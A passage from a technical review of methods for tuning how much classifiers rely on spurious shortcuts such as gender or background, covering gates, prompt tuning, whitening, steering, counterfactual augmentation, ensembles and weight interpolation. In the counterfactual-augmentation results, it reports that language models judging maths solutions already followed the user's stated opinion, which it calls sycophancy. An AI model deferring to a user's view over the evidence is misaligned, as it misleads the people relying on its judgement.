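| Hateful, abusive, spam or normal tweet | Dialect (50%) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 92.9% | 67.5% |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user | Gender (50%) | 93.6% | 93.8% | 69.6% | 55.3% |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user | Age group (20%) | 93.6% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 21.3% |

Between the extremes, leakage fell steadily as ω rose, while task accuracy stayed about the same. Individual predictions can still change. In one example, the model at ω = 0 misclassified a female physician as a nurse, and raising ω shifted the probabilities of the two occupations.

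These results are weaker evidence about shortcuts than they seem. Masoudian and colleagues repeated training examples in the biographies and the hate-speech tweets until the attribute was balanced within each label. In the biographies, gender then no longer predicts occupation in the training data, so λ(s) is zero and the network has little to gain from using gender. That may be why removing the information did not reduce accuracy. The test data also came from the same distribution as the rest of each dataset, so the experiments do not show what happens when the link between attribute and label changes.

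Leakage is also an imperfect measure of reliance, since a network can carry information that its last layer doesn't use. Masoudian and colleagues compared how often the classifier recognised each label correctly in the two groups. The gap shrank slightly for the biographies and the hate-speech tweets as ω rose, but they agree with earlier work that reducing leakage doesn't necessarily reduce the gap.

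One experiment tested intermediate settings on a search engine that ranks passages for 215 queries. The aim is for the top ten passages to be gender-neutral. Search quality is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant passage always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The comparison models have no gates and were each trained separately with a penalty on non-neutral results.

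| Model | Search quality | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, ω = 0 | 0.234 | 0.903 |
| Gates, ω = 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.917 |
| Gates, ω = 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.942 |
| Gates, ω = 1 | 0.168 | 0.970 |
| Separate model, penalty 5 | 0.183 | 0.943 |
| Separate model, penalty 20 | 0.079 | 0.972 |

At equal neutrality, the single model with gates had better search quality than the models trained for that level. The first 0.4 of ω brings only about a fifth of the total gain in neutrality and the last 0.2 brings about two fifths, although the paper calls the control linear. A user who wants half the effect would have to set ω a little below 0.8. Controlling a shortcut this way would also require measuring how ω relates to the reliance setting c. At best, ω covers the range from c = 1 to c = 0, so it can't reverse or strengthen a shortcut.

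Gates in the same model can also interfere with each other. When Masoudian and colleagues gave one model separate gates for gender and age, changing one gate's sensitivity, ω, also changed the leakage of the other attribute. One of the combinations with the least leakage of both attributes had ω at 1 for age but only 0.1 for gender.

### One small prompt for each preference

In *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*, Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024) study shortcuts directly and control the trade-off between groups. The designer gives each group a number, called its preference, and these numbers form a preference vector. Training multiplies each group's loss by its preference and pushes the products toward equality, so a group with a preference of 2 should end up with half the loss of a group with a preference of 1.

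At each training step, the method computes a gradient for every group and looks for a weighted combination that brings the products closer together without increasing the loss of the group that is currently worst. This requires solving a small optimisation problem with one unknown per group, which adds little computation when there are four groups. Once the products are almost equal, the method follows the plain average of the gradients.

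Each new preference vector requires a new training run. To reduce the training required, Phan and colleagues freeze a large pretrained network and train only a prompt, a few extra vectors that the network processes along with the image. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the prompt has about 94,000 parameters, roughly 0.1% of the number in the vision transformer they use. (The paper's introduction gives 0.01%, which doesn't fit that count.) A designer can train prompts for several preference vectors and store them with one copy of the network, so that the user can switch between them immediately.

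The table shows the effect of the preference vector on CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. Each model trained for one pass through the data.

| Preferences | Dark hair, larger group (44%) | Dark hair, smaller group (41%) | Blond women (14%) | Blond men (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92.9% | 93.4% | 92.8% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Double for blond men | 92.0% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 95.6% | 91.9% |
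| Double for blond women | 91.2% | 91.8% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 92.0% |

Doubling the preference for blond women raised accuracy for blond men by almost as many points as doubling the preference for blond men did. Accuracy rose for both blond groups and fell for both dark-haired groups, so the classifier mainly became more likely to answer "blond", which is a change in its decision threshold rather than in its reliance on gender. If it relied less on gender, accuracy would rise for blond men and dark-haired women, whose gender points to the wrong label, and fall for blond women and dark-haired men.

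To change how much the classifier relies on a shortcut, a designer has to adjust the preferences in pairs. Phan and colleagues did this on Waterbirds with a larger pretrained model. They raised the preference for landbirds on land to 2 and for waterbirds on water to 1.5, the two groups whose background matches the bird. Average accuracy rose from 95.6% to 97.0%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.2%. A prompt from standard training had 97.4% average and 84.3% worst-group accuracy, so the adjustment closed most of the gap in average accuracy while lowering worst-group accuracy by less than two points.

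The paper's main comparison is harder to interpret because it uses two different types of network. The 93.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds comes from a vision transformer, while the 86.7% listed for group DRO comes from a ResNet-50, an older network. Phan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with their balancing method and report 91.9% worst-group accuracy, which suggests that most of the improvement does not depend on the newer network. But they list an average accuracy of 90.9% for that model, and an average over groups can't be lower than the worst group, so one of these numbers must be wrong or measure something else.

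### Making features uncorrelated

In *Controllable Feature Whitening for Hyperparameter-Free Bias Mitigation*, Cho, Cho and colleagues freeze all but the last layer of a network from standard training, and train a second network to recognise the shortcut. They then apply a transformation called whitening, which makes all the features of the two networks uncorrelated with one another. A new linear classifier predicts the label from the first network's whitened features. No linear function of the second network's whitened features can predict anything in the features this classifier uses.

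The setting is a mixing weight between 0 and 1 that determines the data on which the features must be uncorrelated. At 0, the training data are used unchanged. At 1, all groups count equally, which removes the link between label and shortcut. As shown in the previous section, removing all correlation in the unchanged training data also removes part of the core feature and can push c below zero. In theory, counting the groups equally avoids this.

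Cho and colleagues tested the method on photographs of faces labelled young or old. Gender was the shortcut, and only 0.5% of the training images were exceptions to it.

| Method | Accuracy on unbiased test data | Accuracy on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.0% | 56.9% |
| Whitening, mixing weight 0 | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Whitening, mixing weight 0.25 | 83.9% | 78.1% |

With a mixing weight of 0, accuracy is 0.6 points higher on the exceptions than on the test data as a whole. A slightly negative c would have this effect, but the difference could also be chance. As the weight rises towards 1, the gap between ordinary images and exceptions grows again. Cho and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because counting the groups equally makes a small number of images count heavily. Both ends of the scale are meant to remove the shortcut, under different definitions of removal,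 and neither corresponds to c = 1.

The paper calls the method hyperparameter-free because a mixing weight of 0.25 worked well on all four of its datasets. On CelebA, a dataset of face images, this weight gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.0%. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because the weight was chosen using results on the same dataset.

Changing the mixing weight changes the features that the linear classifier receives, so a new value apparently requires retraining that classifier and the shortcut network, but not the large frozen network. ConGater's ω is more flexible because the user can change it for every input without retraining.

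### Steering a frozen model

Activation steering changes a model's internal features while it runs, without retraining the model itself. In Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, the change to an internal feature h has the form

new h = h + strength × (a × h + b)

Here *a* and *b* are numbers found in advance for each feature, and the user sets the strength. ConGater's gates also fit this form, with *b* = 0 and *a* depending on the input.

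Monteiro Paes and colleagues apply the method to a model that answers questions about images. A visually impaired user might ask which person in the room is the doctor, and the model might pick only the man. For each occupation, they check whether the model's answers more often follow the gender stereotype or go against it. They then search for a and b by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 for an answer of the more common kind and +1 for any other answer, which pushes the two kinds towards being equally common. A penalty on the size of a and b keeps most of them at zero, and a limit on how far the model's outputs may move from the original ones protects its other abilities. The paper reports that the method intervenes on less than 0.005% of the model's parameters.

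As with ConGater, training happens only at full strength, and results at lower strengths depend on the effect fading smoothly. The training goal also differs from accuracy. A model that named people at random would meet the goal perfectly, because it would follow the stereotype and go against it equally often. The limit on changes to the outputs discourages such solutions. To control a shortcut, a designer would also have to test accuracy at several strengths, on data with different agreement rates.

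Monteiro Paes and colleagues also warn against averaging the gender gap over occupations. A hiring model that prefers men both as doctors and as nurses follows the stereotype for doctors and goes against it for nurses, so the average gap can be zero even though every answer depends on gender. They report that earlier steering methods often reduced this average gap while increasing the typical gap within an occupation. Averaging can similarly hide reliance on any shortcut that affects different classes in opposite directions.

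### Editing the shortcut in the input

Steering and gates both require access to a model's internals. If a person or program can edit the shortcut, a user can control the model's reliance on it without that access. Matton and colleagues, whose log-odds formula appears in the second section, developed such a method for language models, called counterfactual test-time augmentation (CTTA).

Suppose a model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and in its training data most attorneys were men and most paralegals were women. A second language model rewrites each new biography in two versions, one about a man and one about a woman, and leaves everything else as it was. The classifier gives a probability for each version, and the method takes a weighted average:

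P(Y=1) = Σₛ wₛ × P(Y=1 | text edited to shortcut value s)

The average always includes both versions, so the gender in the original text no longer affects it, as long as the weights don't depend on that gender.

Matton and colleagues prove that if the weight for each shortcut value s is P(s | core), the weighted average is exactly the probability based on the core content alone, which is the best prediction that ignores the shortcut. Here P(s | core) is the probability that a training text with this core content has shortcut value s. The result follows from the law of total probability: Σₛ P(s | core) × P(Y=1 | core, s) = P(Y=1 | core).

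The next table applies this to a two-valued shortcut that is right 90% of the time in training, where the classes are equally common. The last column uses a weight of 1/2 for both versions.

| Probability of class 1 from the core alone | Version pointing to class 1 | Version pointing to class 0 | Best weight on the first version | Average with the best weights | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
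| 50% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 95.5% | 20.6% | 0.66 | 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 50.0% | 0.82 | 90% | 74% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 91.7% | 0.89 | 99% | 96% |

The best weights depend on the text. For example, biographies that sound like an attorney's were more often about men in the training data, so the male version gets more weight.

Equal weights give uncalibrated probabilities that are too close to 50%, but they put the texts in the right order, as do any fixed weights. By the log-odds formula, the log-odds of each version are the core log-odds plus a constant λ(s). Stronger core evidence for class 1 therefore raises the probability of every version, and with it any fixed average of them. The AUC depends only on the order, so it is the same as with the best weights.

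A classifier can rank examples correctly and still mislabel them, because the 50% threshold may now be in the wrong place. This happened in one of Matton and colleagues' two tasks, where a model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The shortcut is a final sentence in which the user calls the solution correct, calls it incorrect, or is unsure. In the training data, "incorrect" accompanied 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones, and the other two sentences shared the rest equally. Both "correct" and "unsure" therefore multiply the odds that a solution is right by 19, while "incorrect" divides them by 19. With equal weights, two of the three versions push the average towards judging the solution correct. By the formula, the average predicted probability passes 50% once the core evidence alone implies a 13% chance that the solution is right. In the experiment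 with models fine-tuned on whole texts, equal weights gave an AUC of 0.70 but an accuracy of only 52% on test data with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

### Choosing the weights without training data

A user without the training data doesn't know P(s | core). Matton and colleagues estimate it from the model itself, since a language model can also compute how probable a text is. If the male version of an attorney's biography is twice as probable as the female one, it gets twice the weight. They call this Model-Weighted CTTA. It gives the best weights under two assumptions:

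- The probabilities that the model gives to texts match the distribution of the data from which it learned to classify.
- The edited versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut. If the editor produces clumsier sentences for one gender, for example, that version gets too little weight.

Either assumption can fail, and wrong weights that vary from text to text can spoil the ranking too. Equal weights are therefore the safer choice when in doubt. Select-CTTA decides between them with three tests on a batch of new texts, none of which needs labels:

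1. **Shortcut strength.** For each pair of shortcut values, the method computes how much the log-odds change on average when the editor replaces one value with the other. If the largest change is below 0.5, it uses equal weights. All possible averages are then within 0.5 log-odds of each other, so better weights could hardly help.
2. **Collapsed weights.** If the typical (median) weight on one shortcut value is above 0.8, the method uses equal weights. The same limit applies within the pair of values with the largest change in log-odds. Nearly constant weights of this kind may come from the editor's style and not from the content.
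3. **Agreement between the two uses of the model.** Suppose that changing "woman" to "man" makes the classifier lean towards "attorney". The male version should then get more weight in biographies that sound more like an attorney's. The method ranks the texts by that weight and by their average log-odds, and uses equal weights if the correlation between the two rankings is below 0.5.

Matton and colleagues fixed these thresholds before running the tests. The second threshold suits data with equally common classes. When one class is much more common, the best weights are more lopsided, so this threshold should be higher.

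### Results on two tasks and six models

The six models are small open ones from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned each model in two ways, on all the words of the training texts or only on the answer. They also tested the models without fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning data for the biographies, gender pointed to the right occupation 95% of the time. This link was the same in one test set, absent in another and reversed in the third. The table shows average AUC over the six models.

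| Task and fine-tuning | Original text, link reversed | Original text, no link | Original text, link as in training | Select-CTTA, all test sets | Fine-tuned on balanced data, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all words | 0.062 | 0.563 | 0.961 | 0.725 | 0.703 |
| Mathematics, answer only | 0.077 | 0.583 | 0.964 | 0.676 | 0.788 |
| Mathematics, none | 0.113 | 0.549 | 0.948 | 0.609 | – |
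| Occupation, all words | 0.271 | 0.747 | 0.988 | 0.921–0.930 | 0.949 |
| Occupation, answer only | 0.378 | 0.793 | 0.992 | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Occupation, none | 0.762 | 0.789 | 0.814 | 0.792 | – |

Select-CTTA made the results nearly independent of the link. It also improved the AUC when there was no link, most for the fine-tuned models. For the occupations, it came close to models fine-tuned on balanced data. For mathematics, how close it came depended on how the models were fine-tuned. With fine-tuning on the answer only, balanced data gave an AUC of 0.788 and Select-CTTA gave 0.676. Accuracy on the reversed test set differed more, at 71.5% for balanced data and 52.1% for Select-CTTA, partly because of the misplaced threshold described above.

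Before fine-tuning on the artificial link, the models relied on the user's opinion almost as much as they did afterward. Their AUC before fine-tuning was 0.948 when the opinion was usually right and 0.113 when it was usually wrong. Language models' tendency to agree with the user, known as sycophancy, was thus a shortcut they already had.

The tests mostly selected the model's own weights after fine-tuning on all words, and always selected equal weights without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the answer only, they again favoured equal weights. This fits the first assumption, because a model trained only on the answer hasn't learned how probable the training texts are. In that case, using the model's weights would have lowered the AUC on the occupations from 0.945 with equal weights to 0.814. Where the assumption was more plausible, the model's weights gave much better calibrated predictions.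 On the occupations, after fine-tuning on all words and with the link reversed, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency was 5.1 points with the model's weights and 17.6 with equal weights.

In the first row of the table, Select-CTTA unexpectedly had a higher AUC than balanced fine-tuning. Matton and colleagues suggest that this is because the weights carry information about the label. A model that has learned the link assigns a higher probability to "I think this solution is correct" after a solution that looks right. This gives the method a second source of evidence about whether the solution is correct, which the balanced model lacks.

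A simpler method did as well as Select-CTTA on one of the reversed test sets. It scores ten biographies per gender that contain nothing about work, then divides each later prediction by the average score for that gender. After fine-tuning on all words, its AUC on the occupations was 0.933 with the link reversed, but only 0.886 with no link and 0.804 with the link as in training. The method had overcorrected, making gender count in the opposite direction (a negative c), which testing only on reversed data would not have shown.

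The occupation results are probably somewhat optimistic because the test set contains only those paralegals' biographies that the editing model could successfully rewrite as male, female and neutral. The rewriting is also elaborate, with one version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, making the edits, another checking them, and five automatic checks afterwards. In the mathematics task, editing means replacing one sentence, so it is exact and takes almost no effort. In both tasks, the classifier has to run once for each shortcut value, and the user has to know the shortcut and all its values. Using the model's own weights also requires access to the probabilities of input words, which many commercial services don't provide.

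### Restoring part of the shortcut

CTTA removes the shortcut completely, even where it would have helped. On test data with the same link as in training, the AUC for mathematics fell from 0.961 to 0.725 after fine-tuning on all words. But the prediction for the original text is still available, and together with the averaged prediction it shows how much the shortcut contributed. The log-odds formula implies that a user could add back any share of this contribution:

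log-odds(c) = averaged log-odds + c × (original log-odds − averaged log-odds)

With the best weights, the averaged log-odds equal those of the core alone, and the difference in brackets equals λ(s). The formula then gives the core log-odds plus cλ(s), which is the control described in the second section. This use is an inference from the formula, as Matton and colleagues propose and test only the removal.

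For one text in the worked table, the core evidence gives class 1 a probability of 70%, and the shortcut also points to class 1. The averaged log-odds are 0.85 and the original log-odds are 3.04. The probability of class 1 is the original 95.5% at c = 1, 87.5% at c = 0.5, 70% at c = 0, and 20.6% at c = −1. Changing c requires no further queries to the model, since both predictions are already available.

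Equal weights would distort this scale, because they give averages that are too close to 50%. A user could instead average the log-odds of the edited versions, which gives the core log-odds plus a constant. The constant is zero if the shortcut has two values and is equally reliable in both classes. In the mathematics task it would be about 0.98 in favour of "correct", and the user would have to subtract it or move the threshold.

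A single value of c works only if the shortcut shifts the log-odds by about the same amount in every text. To check this, the user can compute the difference in log-odds between the edited male and female versions of each text and see how much it varies across texts. If it varies a lot, the same c would remove too much of the shortcut in some texts and too little in others. The cause is either that the core and the shortcut are entangled, that the editor has changed more than the shortcut, or that the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

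## Combining predictors that use the shortcut with predictors that do not

The formula at the end of the previous section needs two predictions for each input, one that uses the shortcut and one that doesn't. These can also come from two separate models, a standard one and a robust one trained to ignore the shortcut. If a user gives weight w to the standard model's log-odds and 1 − w to the robust model's, then w equals the reliance setting c, provided that both models have learned the core feature equally well and give accurate probabilities. Real pairs of models may meet neither condition, and a designer still has to decide how to choose w.

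### Calibrated ensembles

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, let the models' confidence set the balance. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a standard model and a robust model, such as one from group DRO.
2. Divide each model's class scores by a number T, the temperature. Choose T so that the model's average confidence on held-out ID data equals its accuracy there.
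3. Average the two models' probabilities for each class, and predict the class with the highest average.

With two classes, the ensemble takes the more confident model's label whenever the two models disagree. Suppose a photograph shows a waterbird on land. The robust model is calibrated and gives "waterbird" a probability of 80%. The standard model gives "waterbird" log-odds of −3, which means a probability of 95% for "landbird". The average probability for "waterbird" is 42%, so the ensemble mislabels the bird. But if the standard model is overconfident and calibrating it takes a temperature of T = 3, its log-odds shrink to −1, which means 73% for "landbird". The average for "waterbird" is then 53%, so the ensemble labels the bird correctly.

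Kumar and colleagues tested eleven natural shifts, such as satellite images from a new region or photographs instead of sketches. They also tested Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments, where the shortcut is misleading for some groups. The table shows average accuracy. The last ensemble figure is derived from their reported averages for the eleven natural shifts and for all fourteen shifts.

| Test data | Standard model | Robust model | Calibrated ensemble |
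|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts, ID | 88.7% | 86.8% | 90.3% |
| Natural shifts, OOD | 65.2% | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| Three shortcut datasets, ID | 88.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Three shortcut datasets, worst group | 60.9% | 83.2% | About 75% |

On the natural shifts, the mixed ensemble of one standard and one robust model was more accurate than either model alone, both ID and OOD. Part of this gain comes simply from averaging two models. On six datasets, an ensemble of two robust models had an OOD accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 76.5% for the mixed ensemble. Including a standard model mainly helped on ID data, where the mixed ensemble's accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 89.7% for the two robust models.

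On the three shortcut datasets, the ensemble lost about eight points of worst-group accuracy compared with the robust model alone.

### Why the ensemble fails when the shortcut misleads

Kumar and colleagues prove that adding the two models' log-odds is the best way to combine them on ID data if both models are calibrated, the classes are equally common, and the models' outputs are independent given the label. This sum is the log-odds formula again, with the robust model supplying the core log-odds and the standard model supplying λ(s). With two classes, averaging the probabilities gives the same labels as adding the log-odds.

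They then prove that the ensemble is at least as accurate as either model on two kinds of OOD data:

- The shortcut is missing. A model that recognises bears by the shaggy mane of the sloth bear finds no mane on a polar bear. If it then gives every class the same probability, the robust model decides alone.
- The evidence from both models weakens by the same factor. This leaves the class with the highest total unchanged.

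If the shortcut is anticorrelated, meaning that it now points to the wrong label more often than the right one, the ensemble's accuracy lies between the two models'. The ensemble's prediction differs from the robust model's only when the standard model's evidence is strong enough to change it. Because that evidence now usually points to the wrong label, these changes cause more errors than they correct on average.

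Kumar and colleagues say that combining the models works if there are no anticorrelated shortcuts, but the worked example in the second section shows that this condition isn't strict enough. Suppose the standard model uses only the shortcut, which is right in 90% of the training examples, and the robust model uses only the core feature.

| Shortcut in the new data | Shortcut-only model | Robust model | Ensemble |
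|---|---|---|---|
| As in training (q = 0.9) | 90.0% | 84.1% | 93.0% |
| Missing from the input | 50.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Present, but with no link to the label (q = 0.5) | 50.0% | 84.1% | 72.1% |
| Reversed (q = 0.1) | 10.0% | 84.1% | 51.3% |

In the third row, the ensemble is 12 points less accurate than the robust model, even though the shortcut isn't anticorrelated. The shortcut-only model becomes less confident only when the shortcut is missing, and here the backgrounds are still present, so it is as confident as it was in training.

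A standard model usually learns something about the core feature too. If it uses both features ideally, the ensemble of the two models gives the same labels as c = 0.5. The ensemble is then slightly less accurate than the standard model on ID data, because the robust model has no information that the standard model lacks. This fits the ID results on the three shortcut datasets, where the ensemble was always slightly less accurate than the better of the two models (for example, 91.4% against 92.8% on CivilComments). Its average across the datasets was higher only because the robust model was the better one on Waterbirds.

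A designer might instead choose the weights that give the best ID accuracy. Kumar and colleagues found that this lowered average OOD accuracy over the fourteen shifts to 72.1%, compared with 74.7% for the calibrated ensemble and 73.1% for an uncalibrated plain average. On CivilComments, tuning the weights of the class scores gave a worst-group accuracy of 60.3%, compared with 76.0% for the plain average and 84.2% for the robust model. Relying on the shortcut improves ID accuracy, so tuning on ID data favours the standard model. The designer needs information about the new data to set w well, and the next section covers how to estimate it without labels.

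### Weight interpolation

An ensemble has to run two networks for every prediction. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, avoid this by averaging the networks' parameters instead of their outputs. Their method, WiSE-FT, starts with a pretrained model such as CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the web. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training (zero-shot) by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a pelican" and picking the closest match. The designer fine-tunes a copy on labelled data and then computes

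θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where θ₀ are the zero-shot parameters, θ₁ are the fine-tuned ones, and α is between 0 and 1. Trying another α requires no new training.

If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores, so α has the same effect as w. This equivalence doesn't hold when fine-tuning changes every layer. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a useless network, since the same unit may respond to beaks in one and to water in the other. WiSE-FT avoids this problem because the fine-tuned network starts from the zero-shot one. Wortsman and colleagues observed that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two networks' weights, but they call the exact reason an open problem.

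They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted datasets, which include sketches, artworks and objects in unusual scenes.

| α | Whole network: ImageNet | Whole network: five shifts | Last layer only: ImageNet | Last layer only: five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6% | 73.4% | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 68.6% | 85.2% | 72.6% |

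When the whole network is fine-tuned, accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted data both first rise with α. Accuracy on the shifted data peaks at 77.4% and then falls below the zero-shot model's. ImageNet accuracy peaks at 87.1% and then falls only slightly. Increasing α therefore raises one accuracy while lowering the other over only part of the range, and α = 0.5 is better than both endpoints on both measures. Wortsman and colleagues recommend this value when the designer knows nothing about the new data.

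Adjusting α also has more predictable effects than adjusting the fine-tuning itself. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on the shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. A designer could not have told from ImageNet accuracy alone which learning rate was safer.

### Does interpolation control shortcuts?

These results are about natural shifts in general. WiSE-FT also raised accuracy by 3.5 points on FMoW's satellite images and by 6.2 points on iWildCam's wildlife camera images. But as the third section explained, FMoW's test images do not reverse the correlations in its training data.

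Wortsman and colleagues' own explanation gives a reason to doubt that the gains carry over to misleading shortcuts. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, the zero-shot model was more confident on most shifted data, and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet. The more accurate model therefore tended to determine the combined prediction. This resembles the case where the shortcut is missing, since a sketch lacks many of the cues in a photograph. But a misleading background still gives the fine-tuned model a cue to use, so that model would probably stay confident.

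Interpolation also needs a zero-shot model that doesn't use the shortcut. *StarFT* (2025) reports that on Waterbirds, a zero-shot CLIP model's average accuracy was 61 points higher than its worst-group accuracy. Some of that gap could come from a general preference for one of the two labels. But if much of it comes from the background, α = 0 does not correspond to c = 0, and no interpolation setting ignores the shortcut. *StarFT* changes the fine-tuning to discourage reliance on the shortcut, which reduced the gap to 50 points.

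Interpolating in a straight line between the two networks' parameters may also hurt performance. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained some networks on small photographs with an added box whose position revealed the class, and others on the same photographs without the box. Only the networks trained with the box relied on it. Some networks along the straight line between the two kinds performed poorly, even after the researchers reordered the units to match. Curved paths without this drop existed, but finding one takes extra training.

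Lubana and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned network, by contrast, usually has a good straight path to its starting point, and they warn that plain fine-tuning may leave its reliance on a shortcut unchanged. If so, WiSE-FT may work best when the two networks use mostly the same features, and α would then have little effect on the shortcut. Their result is that networks without a good straight path must rely on different features, but this does not imply that networks with one rely on the same features. Their experiments also used small networks and artificial cues.

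*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) found that a middle value of α was no longer close to the best when it combined WiSE-FT with its own method of fine-tuning on masked images. The paper suggests that this training may have moved the parameters out of the region where linear interpolation works. Before using α to control a shortcut, a designer should therefore plot accuracy against α on data with several agreement rates.

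### Introspective distillation

Calibrated ensembles and WiSE-FT combine models that are already trained. *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* (Niu and Zhang, 2021) instead combines two teacher models while training a third model, the student. The method's main application is answering questions about images, where the wording of the question is a shortcut. In the dataset VQA-CP v2, for example, most questions that begin "what sports" have the answer "tennis" in the training data and "baseball" in the test data.

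Both teachers come from one model with a separate branch for the shortcut, similar to the products of experts in the fourth section. The ID teacher's prediction includes the branch's contribution, and the OOD teacher's prediction excludes it. For each training example, let L_ID and L_OOD be the two teachers' losses on the true answer. The student then learns to reproduce

target = w_ID × true answer + (1 − w_ID) × OOD teacher's prediction, where w_ID = L_ID / (L_ID + L_OOD)

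The ID teacher only helps set the weight. Niu and Zhang use the true answer in place of its prediction, because the true answer is more accurate.

Suppose the OOD teacher gives the true answer a probability of 60%. If the shortcut helps and the ID teacher gives the true answer 90%, then w_ID is 0.17 and the student's target for that answer is 67%. If the shortcut misleads and the ID teacher gives the true answer 30%, then w_ID is 0.70 and the target is 88%. As in confidence regularisation, the student learns to be less confident on examples that the shortcut makes easy.

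The table shows accuracy for three existing debiasing methods, with and without introspective distillation. LMH is the learned-mixin method with a penalty, described in the fourth section. CSS adds artificial training examples to LMH, and CF-VQA subtracts an estimate of the shortcut's effect. The middle column shows accuracy on 8,000 examples held out from the VQA-CP training data. VQA v2 is a related dataset with a much weaker link between question and answer.

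| Method | VQA-CP test, link reversed | VQA-CP held out, link as in training | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.8% | – | 63.4% |
| LMH | 52.0% | 58.4% | 56.4% |
| LMH with distillation | 51.3% | 63.7% | 62.1% |
| CSS | 59.0% | 53.9% | 57.0% |
| CSS with distillation | 60.2% | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| CF-VQA | 55.1% | 57.9% | 60.9% |
| CF-VQA with distillation | 55.2% | 60.0% | 63.4% |

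Distillation recovered between two and six points of ID accuracy and changed accuracy on the reversed data by little more than a point. Niu and Zhang emphasise the VQA v2 results, but the middle column is a better test of how much accuracy a model loses when the link holds, because its examples come from the same source as the training data. They give no figure for standard training in that column, so it is unclear how much of the loss remains after distillation.

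They also averaged the two LMH teachers with fixed weights. Raising the ID teacher's weight from 0 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on the reversed data from 52.0% to 47.4% and raised it on VQA v2 from 56.4% to 59.3%. At a weight of 0.5, accuracy was 40.7% on the reversed data and 63.3% on VQA v2. No fixed weight came close to matching the student on both datasets, where it scored 51.3% and 62.1%.

Some of this advantage comes simply from training a new model. A student that learned only from the LMH OOD teacher scored 52.9% and 59.1%, achieving almost half of the gain on VQA v2.

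The method also worked on a reading task with a different shortcut. Niu and Zhang trained BERT on passages in which the answer was always in the first sentence. With standard training, its F1 score was 86.4 when the answer was in the first sentence of a test passage and 16.2 when it was elsewhere. With the learned-mixin method, the scores were 85.2 and 79.8, and adding distillation raised them to 87.0 and 80.0.

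Introspective distillation gives the designer limited control over how much the student relies on the shortcut. The losses set w_ID for each example, so the designer has no overall strength to adjust, and changing the balance would require training another student. When the OOD teacher is weak, Niu and Zhang prefer a variant in which w_ID is always 0 or 1. They name the student's heavy dependence on the OOD teacher as the method's main limitation.

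### Post-hoc control of a mixture of experts

So far, someone has had to supply a robust model or a model of the shortcut. Honda and colleagues use a single network and don't tell it what the shortcut is. They replace the last layer of BERT with several small classifiers, called experts, and a router that gives each expert a weight for each input. Write p_k(y | x) for expert k's probability of label y, and π_k(x) for its weight. The normal prediction is the weighted average

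p(y | x) = Σₖ π_k(x) p_k(y | x)

Ideally, different experts respond to different features, so that one might rely on word overlap and another on negation. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because the router can send everything to the same expert. Honda and colleagues therefore add a penalty when examples in the same training batch get similar router weights. They measure the similarity of two examples by multiplying their weights for each expert and adding the products. With two experts, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have a similarity of 0.74, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a similarity of 0.18. For each example, the penalty ignores the few most similar examples, so that those with the same pattern can still share an expert.

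After training, the user chooses one of three rules:

- **Router:** use the weighted average above, with no control.
- **Uniform:** give all K experts the same weight, 1/K.
- **Pessimistic:** find the lowest probability that any expert gives to each label, and choose the label for which this is highest. In symbols, the answer is argmax over y of min over k of p_k(y | x).

Suppose three experts each choose between "entailment" and "non-entailment". The router gives a weight of 0.9 to the first expert, which relies on word overlap, and 0.05 to each of the other two.

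| Experts' probabilities of entailment | Router | Uniform | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 30%, 10% | 74%: entailment | 40%: non-entailment | Lowest values 10% and 20%: non-entailment |
| 97%, 30%, 10% | 89%: entailment | 46%: non-entailment | Lowest values 10% and 3%: entailment |

With two labels, the pessimistic rule depends only on the most extreme expert on each side, so an expert that is very confident because of the shortcut can still determine the answer, as in the second row.

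Honda and colleagues derive this rule from a worst-case argument. If the true probabilities are an unknown mixture of the experts' probabilities, then the worst mixture for any label puts all its weight on the expert that gives that label the lowest probability. The pessimistic rule picks the label whose lowest probability is highest. This protects against wrong router weights, but not fully against a reversed shortcut. If word overlap starts to indicate non-entailment, and every expert either doesn't use overlap or uses it as a sign of entailment, no mixture of them matches the true probabilities.

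### Results with and without control

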